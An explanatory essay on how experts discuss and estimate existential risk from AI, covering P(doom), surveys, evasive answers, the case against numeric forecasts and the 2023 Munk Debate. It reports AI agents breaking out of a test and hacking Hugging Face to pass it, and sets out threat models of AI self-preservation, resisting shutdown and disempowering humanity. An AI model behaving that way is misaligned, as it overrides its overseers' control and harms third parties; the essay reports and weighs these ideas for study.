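# What experts say in public about catastrophic AI risk, and what surveys show they believe

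## What experts are asked, and who counts as an expert

Since 2023, legislators, journalists and event hosts have repeatedly asked people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) whether the technology could end humanity. The answers differ widely, partly because experts disagree about AI and partly because of the wording of the question, the kind of expert who answers and the occasion.

At a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. Altman replied at some length about employment, on which he was optimistic (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Another witness, Professor Gary Marcus, then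 observed that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman answered that it was for the industry to "cause significant harm to the world". He gave no probability and did not mention extinction. Two weeks later, he signed a public statement that mentioned extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

What Altman said that day is on record, but others can only infer what he believed about the chance of extinction from his earlier remark and his later signature, and they may be wrong. One witness's answer is also hardly evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. Learning that requires putting the same question to a large number of researchers, and even then their answers show only what they chose to write down. People can also interpret recorded words differently. A commentator in The Japan Times (2023) found Altman's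 "significant harm" vaguer and more frightening than the senator's worry about jobs, yet the phrase is much milder than the remark Blumenthal had just quoted to him.

### Extinction, disempowerment and P(doom)

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction, in which no one remains alive, or disempowerment, in which people survive but suffer a permanent and severe loss of control over their future. Disempowerment could happen, for instance, if AI systems made the important decisions and nobody could take those decisions back. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a route to each outcome in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. In the slow route, to disempowerment, people hand the work of offices, universities and governments to machines and gradually lose their own abilities, until they can no longer take the work back. In the fast route, to extinction,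 the machines judge humans to be a threat and kill them.

An existential catastrophe differs from a very large disaster in being permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, as with the Black Death. They reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never regain its full potential, and they include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Other writers might draw the boundary differently and leave that case out, since some humans would still be in charge.

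P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often quote it with neither a definition nor a date, so its meaning varies. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. The hosts of Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) used it much more broadly. When they asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, the title question, he gave about a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone and about a 70 percent chance of some catastrophe, and the hosts called the 70 percent his P(doom). By the definition in the first sentence, his P(doom) should lie between those two numbers, because existential catastrophes include more than extinction but not every catastrophe.

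### One belief, several numbers

Deadlines and conditions can change an estimate as much as definitions do. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI within ten years, 80 percent within 100 years and 90 percent ever. Suppose she also thinks that, whenever it arrives, there is a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe soon afterwards, and that AI could cause one in no other way. Her probability of a catastrophe in any period is then the chance that someone builds superhuman AI in that period, multiplied by 20 percent.

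| How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI ... | Calculation | Her truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| within ten years? | 0.30 × 0.20 | 6% |
| within 100 years? | 0.80 × 0.20 | 16% |
| ever? | 0.90 × 0.20 | 18% |
| if someone builds superhuman AI? | given directly | 20% |

Journalists can accurately report her estimate as either 6 percent or 20 percent, provided they also print the question she was asked. Suppose a colleague agrees that the risk is 20 percent if superhuman AI arrives, but sees only a 5 percent chance of that happening within ten years. He would put the risk over the next decade at 1 percent. The two would seem to disagree about how dangerous the technology is, when they differ only on when it will arrive. Growiec and Prettner make the distinction explicit by writing p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction given the arrival of transformative AI, meaning machines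 that perform every economically valuable task better than people.

Other conditions concern what people do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10 percent "if we don't change the way things are going", as CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* quoted him. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger gave the same figure for the same period, without the condition. Coxon's overall estimate could be much lower than his conditional one if he expected companies and governments to change course. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that month that he used to give "unconditional probabilities"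 because they were an easy way to express himself. He then stressed the choice between right and wrong paths.

Speakers also differ in which AI systems they mean. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarised an article in which a contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone. The researcher in the table could agree with this and keep her figure of 20 percent, because it refers to a system that nobody has built yet.

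### The argument and the main reply

The case for taking the risk seriously starts with the fact that several companies aim to build AI systems that outperform people at every kind of mental work. Engineers do not write such a system's goals line by line. They train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, until it scores well on its tasks, and they cannot yet reliably tell from the numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. It may therefore acquire a goal its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Growiec and Prettner, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that almost any open-ended goal would give a capable system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. They expect competition to push firms into handing it more and more decisions, and they doubt that anyone could reverse the result. Russell asks, "How do you retain power forever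 over entities more powerful than human beings?" The system would not need to be hostile to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Undark that humans have driven many species to extinction, almost always as a side effect of wanting something else.

Sceptics mostly reply that people notice mistakes and correct them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme and now teaches and invests in AI companies, told CBS News that the extinction scenarios almost assume that tiny errors grow into catastrophic ones while nobody tries to fix them for a decade. He thinks faster progress would lower the risk of extinction, because capable AI would help against other threats such as asteroids. Others dispute particular steps in the scenarios. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature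 and order, and that an attempt would probably fail. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who answered no to Undark's question, pointed to 70 years of failed predictions that human-level AI was near. He also argued that language models could not cope with altered rules of chess, but that claim was about the systems of 2024 and has to be checked again with each new generation.

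Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice a dangerous error while they could still correct it. Growiec and Prettner hold that humanity must get the AI's goals right on the first critical try, while Ng expects years of ordinary repair. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find information that would help them pass. Growiec and Prettner can cite the episode because the agents pursued their task in a way nobody had intended, and Ng can cite it because people found out.

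### Who the experts are

Journalists and survey organisers use the word "expert" for at least five groups of people, and someone in one group may know very little about what people in another know well.

For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research organisation AI Impacts polls researchers who publish at AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest in machine learning. These researchers know how current methods work, where the methods fail and how fast results are improving in their own specialty. But most of them work on a narrow technical problem, and a strong publication record in image recognition, for example, doesn't show that a researcher has thought much about extinction.

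Safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to detect when the systems do not. They are likely to know the arguments about catastrophe and the relevant experiments in detail. But people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to enter the field, so a high average estimate of the risk among safety researchers partly reflects who joined rather than what they learned.

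Employees of frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, may see unreleased systems and internal measurements well before outsiders do. Coxon, for example, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Such employees are well placed to judge how quickly capabilities are growing, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond. They also usually have a financial stake in the company and a duty of confidentiality.

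Scholars of AI's social effects study how workplaces, markets and public institutions adopt a technology. They can say how far an impressive demonstration usually is from widespread use, and many know the history of earlier predictions. Some, like Narayanan, also have technical training, but the discipline does not require it, and their evidence comes from technologies that people have kept under control.

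Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and they may have no special knowledge of AI. They are skilled at turning a loose question into a probability, considering how often comparable things have happened, and revising their estimates when news arrives. They earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to questions that span a century or concern unprecedented events.

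One person can belong to several of these groups. Hubinger, for example, is both a safety researcher and an employee of a frontier company. No one in any of the groups has observed a machine that surpasses people at everything, so they all extrapolate from something else. The groups' typical estimates differ enough that readers learn little from a headline beginning "Experts say" unless it names the group.

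### Where the question comes up

On a panel, several speakers share an hour or two and a moderator chooses the topics, so a speaker can easily finish without having to address catastrophic risk. The event listed in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) was a panel despite its name. A group of experts discussed the future of AI and humanity, a subject that includes much besides extinction. In a staged debate, the speakers must address the motion, but each has agreed to argue for one side and has little reason to volunteer the doubts that a probability would express.

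An interviewer can question one person directly and follow up when the person doesn't answer the question. Marcus's intervention in the Senate served the same purpose. But a broadcast may keep only two or three sentences from a long conversation, and an editor can easily cut a condition such as Coxon's "if".

People invited to sign an open letter can only accept or decline its wording. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wrote that such concerns can be hard to voice and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them. A signature shows that a person was willing to endorse that priority in public, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent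 could sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 60 percent. People who retell the story tend to blur this distinction. Undark's hosts, for example, described the letter as claiming that AI is an existential threat, which is stronger than its text.

An anonymous survey gives everyone the same wording and removes most of the social pressure on respondents, because they answer without an audience or their names attached. However, the organisers cannot ask respondents what they meant or make anyone reply.

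### Median and mean

Survey organisers summarise hundreds of answers in one or two figures, usually the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) or the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number). Suppose five researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 percent. The median and the mean are both 5 percent. If the most worried researcher had said 90 percent instead of 10, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would be 21 percent, three times the highest answer from the other four.

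The median and the mean are both correct, but they measure different things. The median shows what the typical respondent answered, regardless of how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean gives every answer its full weight, which makes sense for a reader who wants to pool the five opinions and has no reason to trust one more than another. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in the same way (in the 2023 round of ESPAI, the mean was well above the median), so a report that "the average researcher" gives some percentage needs to specify whether that is the median or the mean. Neither figure is the share of researchers who are worried. If "worried" means an answer of at least 10 percent, that share is one in five in both versions of the example, although the mean more than quadruples.

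## How experts avoid the question, and when refusing to answer is justified

Avoidance means replying to a question about catastrophe without saying how likely the speaker thinks it is, as Altman did at the Senate hearing. It can be unintentional, and the speaker may still say true and useful things. A direct answer doesn't need a number, since "less likely than a nuclear war" tells the listener a good deal. Some experts decline to give any estimate and explain why they think nobody can give one. Their refusal is principled if their reason counts equally against high and low estimates, and it may then be the most accurate reply available.

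### Changing the subject

Stuart Russell collected many evasive or dismissive replies in "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He adapted the chapter for a magazine as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell chose the quotations himself, and he is a party to the dispute. He believes that AI built in the current way could well be catastrophic, and he directs a research centre that works on an alternative. He put the replies he thought weakest under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to his view, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recounts.

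Some of these replies answer the question directly, though Russell calls most of them denial. The AI100 study group wrote that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Both statements may be wrong, but they show that the speakers think the risk is small, and why.

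Andrew Ng's best-known remark on the subject compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". This addresses when such systems might arrive, but not what would happen once they did. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. A distant date is reassuring only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, talked about the benefits instead, saying that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars". Russell thought this was as odd as calling nuclear safety engineers opponents of electricity.

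Russell took his examples from articles and conferences. AIhub (2023), a website about AI research, published a transcript of experts discussing the question in conversation a few weeks after the extinction statement. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol noted that many leading researchers had signed the statement and asked her colleagues, "Are any of you really worried about this existential threat?"

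Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt turned to policy, saying that the existential threat to humans was the human and that the key was to educate people to use technology responsibly. Later he described the progress of the European Union's AI Act. Someone could favour education and regulation whether they put the risk at one in ten thousand or one in three. He also spoke only about existing systems, saying that "we still only have machine learning" and not machine understanding. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University called ChatGPT "very bad at maths". Both were describing the products of mid-2023, but people who worry about extinction mostly have later systems in mind.

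Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who has also refused to take a survey on such questions, turned to present harms. He called the talk of existential threats "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate ones, such as criminals who fake the voice of a kidnapped daughter. A reviewer of Russell's book similarly complained in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* (Physics Today) that too many people were writing about superintelligence rather than "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". Dietterich added, apparently as a joke, that every species "goes extinct with probability one" and the only question is when, which is true of humans with or without AI.

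Other replies are about the people who worry. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers' fear of mechanical looms. Dietterich said that the two open letters of 2023 were "exactly like fundraising letters", because the organisations behind them depended on donors who feared extinction, though he believed that some signatories, such as the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were genuinely concerned. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that "precious few AI people" knew anything about nuclear weapons. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* made the same complaint about worried insiders' knowledge of the other fields from which they expect an extinction to come.

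Alarmed experts also question their critics' motives. Russell suspected that "tribalism" was behind AI100's claim. Motives matter when deciding how far to trust a speaker, but a charity that raises money for flood defences may still be right about the risk of flooding. Lack of expertise is a better objection when a scenario depends on the missing knowledge. If someone predicts that AI will seize nuclear weapons, for example, it matters whether they know how governments guard those weapons.

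Of the five people Hauert asked, Sanmay Das of George Mason University gave the clearest reply, though he didn't give a number. He said he did not see AI as an existential risk on the scale of nuclear war, biotechnology or climate change, but that he questioned himself when people he greatly respected disagreed.

An expert who declines one invitation to discuss the question may still answer it elsewhere. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined because he considered such debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and he set out four arguments in writing instead. This is Alexander's account, from *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he also calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

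### Two early panels

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI research. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists its 25 members, who included Ng, Etzioni, Dietterich and Kraus. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. One subgroup considered an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves.

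*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. The panel therefore did say whether it expected these things, though without numbers. The subgroup proposed that researchers tell outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and direct attention to shorter-term challenges. It also wanted them to explain why they were comfortable, but the interim report gives hardly any reasons beyond a remark that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The subgroup proposed this reassurance even though some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion better, which Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, expected to clarify how likely one was.

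Bart Selman looked back on the panel in a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote in his slides that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. If better perception was enough to change their minds, they had probably been comfortable in 2009 partly because the field was moving slowly.

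The only known account of the second panel is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, recalled a conference at which most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was very far off. He stood up and asked for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months researchers had made an unexpected advance on the schemas, though scores stayed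 below 80 percent.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who spoke confidently of decades were not relying on any model of future progress. The account is one participant's recollection, and he asked the question to make a point. The panellists may instead have been silent because it is hard to think of the *least* impressive impossible feat on the spot, and embarrassing to get it wrong in front of colleagues. Yudkowsky gave most of them credit for realising how hard such forecasts are. He also asked only about capabilities, so their response is not evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

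### When present harms come first

Experts who respond to a question about extinction by discussing present harms may be making a considered judgement about priorities. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and then argue about what deserves attention. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to focus on whatever others are focusing on. Countries spend little on deflecting asteroids for the same reason. Rules designed for superintelligence could also do harm. For example, limits on the open release of models might hamper efforts to make the industry transparent or to prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues would continue some research on extinction, but they would not rank the risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

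Their ranking depends on how much warning people would get. They argue that an AI system would need humans until machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, and that each step towards such an economy would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Governments could therefore give extinction risk a higher priority later. Russell's asteroid comparison challenges this argument, because a solution might take longer to find than the warning allows. Yudkowsky goes further and expects every warning sign to remain open to dispute until very near the end. Believing that the checkpoints will work is a reason to put present harms first, but experts who merely call extinction a distraction have not given a reason.

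### The case for refusing to give a number

The fullest argument for refusing to answer is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They republished it in September 2026 with "(still)" inserted before "too unreliable" in the title, adding that current estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They ask what readers would think if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would want evidence, and would have no reason to trust the number without it.

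Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can support a probability in three ways: with similar past events (a reference class), a theory from which to calculate it, or a record of accurate forecasts. They find none of these for extinction by AI. They do not deny that people can hold subjective probabilities without such support, and they do not object to this forecasting as an academic activity. But they require support from anyone who wants a government to act on the number, because officials have to justify their decisions to the people those decisions burden.

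An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different data might change the estimate by perhaps 20 percent. For AI, people have suggested several reference classes, or sets of comparable past events, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. But they accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. If uniqueness is a matter of degree, a poor reference class is a reason to give a very wide range, and it rules out a confident low estimate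 as much as a confident high one.

Tetlock is now helping to look for better comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which publishes forecasts of AI disasters by a group of AI models. The disasters range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

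Small losses help experts estimate the risk of large ones only if a theory connects the two. Astronomers have one for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a similar curve for AI. A thousand deaths from a faulty medical system and the escape of a superintelligent one might have quite different causes, and the second could happen without the first. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by comparing computers with the brain, but these estimates leave out the chance of losing control. The case for refusing to answer is strongest when experts are asked about that chance. Russell's reasoning may persuade someone that a capable machine would resist being switched off, but nobody can calculate from it whether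 the risk is 2 percent or 40.

An excellent record on ordinary questions can't rule out that a forecaster's unexplained 1 percent estimate for extinction is far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor show this by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1 percent, so she reports 1 percent even when the true chance is one in a million, which is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, the Brier score, before the first had a 95 percent chance of the better score.

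The numbers are that large because the two forecast different sets of events, so luck in which events each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, as people usually do in a tournament, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than one person could answer. AI models could answer that many, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. Extinction is far from a traditional question, and nobody would be left to score a forecast that turned out too low, so an estimate of one in a million has no better track record than an estimate of 10 percent.

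Heidy Khlaaf objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told CNN. An observer might think the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity survives the decade, the observer's confidence in the 10 percent estimate should fall only to about 47 percent, because survival was very likely under both estimates. Khlaaf is right that the 10 percent estimate is almost impossible to refute, but so is the 0.1 percent estimate.

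Some parts of the argument are easier to check, such as whether a model resists being shut down or whether the laboratory steps in a scenario would work. Eric Xing asked for this kind of evidence when he told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence were "handwaving". He accepted them in conversation or a debate, but wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislated.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's, but their premises support only the narrower conclusion that these figures deserve less trust than an actuary's, because no tested method produced them. An expert may still know more than a layperson about some of the steps that could lead to extinction, such as how often training produces unintended behaviour, and much less about others, such as how governments would react. It therefore makes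 sense to ask experts for their reasons as well as their numbers.

### The guesses behind policy

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about ESPAI, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, defends asking for numbers. She says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", but thinks they are useful for two reasons. First, people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers can show that this is false, as long as the guesses are sincere. Second, officials already rely on guesses about the size of a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully, even if they don't write the odds down.

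A decision can imply an estimate of risk. For example, a safety rule might cost 1 billion dollars and halve the risk of a disaster costing 1 trillion. If the risk is 0.2 percent, halving it is worth 1 billion dollars, so the rule is worth its cost at any higher risk. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the rule has acted as if the risk were below 0.2 percent, even if no minister has named a figure. Real governments have other reasons to reject a rule, including doubt that it would work, so observers cannot infer their estimates from their decisions alone.

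Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say restrictions on the open release of AI models would certainly disadvantage some people for the sake of a speculative risk. Their argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Grace holds that every option involves guesses, because leaving a technology alone is also a decision about other people's safety. In *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, also rejects the idea that officials can treat "speculative risk" as a separate category and give it a low priority.

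The two sides are closer on forecasting itself. Grace thinks people should often respond to the survey's estimates with urgent further analysis rather than act on the exact numbers. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on one of its expert panels. In the preface to the reposted essay, he and Kapoor say they want policymakers to recognise that safety advocates' probabilities don't come from a validated model or method, but that they are not trying to stop advocates from using them.

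### A test of consistency

Listeners can test whether a refusal is principled by checking whether someone who says the risk cannot be estimated also calls it negligible or near certain. Both are estimates, and bold ones, because each rules out almost every other possibility. In Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a journalist calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely, which is consistent. Hinton is also consistent. He put the risk at 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). His figure is far from both extremes, and he doesn't exempt it from his own warning.

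The philosopher Carissa Véliz is a borderline case. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", and that the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. She does not call the risk negligible. But if we are clueless, it is unclear why the low figures would be more plausible than the high ones.

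Among the sceptics' arguments, the one by Richards and colleagues fails the test as written. They write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" the further ahead we forecast, which makes it impractical to plan around such forecasts, yet they call extinction extremely unlikely. If so much is unknown, some of it could make the risk higher than they think. They could repair the argument by claiming ignorance only about when new capabilities will arrive, and by citing the checkpoints as their reason for believing that people would notice in time. But they would still have to defend that belief, because it is also a forecast about the distant future.

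Yudkowsky is a good test case on the alarmed side. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of a big technological development with confidence more than a year or two ahead, though they can sometimes say useful things about its consequences. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The title comes close to claiming certainty, but it is conditional and gives no date, so it doesn't contradict what he wrote about timing. He would fail the test if he named a year by which extinction was almost sure.

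Soares and others who share this view also hold that a self-improving AI would use methods beyond human imagination. A person can be sure of a result without knowing how it will come about. An amateur who plays Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, cannot predict its moves but knows she will lose, because AlphaGo has a long record of wins. No superintelligent system has a record yet, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish by argument alone that one would defeat humanity.

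## Public events at which experts were asked about AI catastrophe

Soares defended his view before two live audiences in March 2026, at Harvard and on a museum panel in New York. Both events are unusually well documented, as are a 2023 debate in Toronto and a set of short written answers from 2025. Transcripts, interviews, votes and a paper show what the organisers asked, what the experts replied and, in two cases, how the audience's opinions changed.

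### The Munk Debate

At the Munk Debates, a series run by a Canadian charity, the audience votes on a motion before and after two teams debate it. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on machine learning, argued for it. Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun, on opposing teams, had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The organisers needed speakers who would commit to a side, and all four had already taken one in public.

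The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023). Tegmark described several routes to catastrophe. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests and wipe people out as a by-product, or someone might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. The route he thought most obvious, yet remarkably little discussed, was that companies, armies and governments that keep people in charge would lose to rivals that hand decisions to AI, until humans controlled nothing and nobody needed them.

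LeCun told Griffiths that safety was "just another engineering problem". He compared asking for safe superhuman AI in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented either yet. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. If they couldn't make the technology safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

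LeCun was confident partly because he expected a safer technology to replace chatbots like ChatGPT. He called these chatbots "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if someone reached human-level intelligence by making them larger. But he didn't believe that would work, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. Nobody had built the safer design he had in mind, and he said "we don't know if it works". By LeCun's own account, then, anyone who expects systems like ChatGPT to reach human level has a reason to worry.

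Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording, covers the opening statements of the other two. Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so science gives no reason why people couldn't build one as capable. He expected this within a few years to a few decades, and feared that such machines might acquire the goal of preserving themselves. Mitchell answered that the scenarios were speculation without scientific evidence. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know that someone who asks it to fix climate change doesn't want humanity wiped out. She also said that terrorists could already find weapon-making instructions without AI, and that the complexity of society would hinder them whether or not they used it.

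Mitchell argued about human extinction in the foreseeable future, while Bengio also counted disempowerment. The motion gave no date. Mitchell and LeCun disagreed with each other too. According to Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and would be docile, while Mitchell thought it was not possible that soon. Von Wendt, who describes himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, suspects this disagreement helped Mitchell and LeCun because LeCun looked like the moderate on the stage.

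### From "is there a risk?" to "what should be done?"

Several speakers went beyond the motion to discuss policy. Mitchell warned that unfounded fears could lead to severe restrictions and deprive society of the benefits of AI in science, health care and education, much as unfounded fears about vaccines might. LeCun recommended open-source AI in his opening statement. Tegmark, who had led a public call to pause AI development, told Griffiths that a pause would let regulation catch up.

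A restriction's drawbacks are a good reason to oppose it, but they don't affect whether the threat exists. A listener who believed in the threat but opposed a pause had only one vote, and may have used it to vote against the pause.

LeCun's argument involved policy in a different way, because his estimate of the risk assumed that people would do safety work. Suppose a listener thought AI had a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if engineers ignored safety, and a 1 percent chance if they worked on it as hard as they had on turbojets. She could vote yes because the danger is real without that work, or no because she expects engineers to do it.

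The speakers gave few numbers. By von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a figure. Von Wendt's summary at first gave Bengio's probability as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected this in a comment, saying that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

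### What the vote measured

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent were for it and 36 percent against. The organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the Munk Debates award victory to the team that gains votes.

A swing depends on how many people each team could still win over. Suppose 1,000 people voted and each team persuaded one in ten of those who disagreed with it. Bengio and Tegmark would lose 67 of their 670 supporters and gain 33 of the other 330, ending with 636, or 64 percent. Two equally persuasive teams would have produced the official result because LeCun and Mitchell started with more people to convert.

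Munk Debates (2023) later mistook the net change of three points for the share of people who changed their opinions, writing that "only 3 percent" of the audience had done so. In the same example, 100 people in 1,000 changed sides, and most of the moves cancelled out.

The final count is also in doubt. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email. They first showed a result of 61 to 39 and later corrected it to 64 to 36. The blog post Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put the gain at four points, possibly because of rounding. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If nobody had changed their mind, but 70 percent of the "yes" voters and 80 percent of the "no" voters had replied, the result would also have been 64 to 36.

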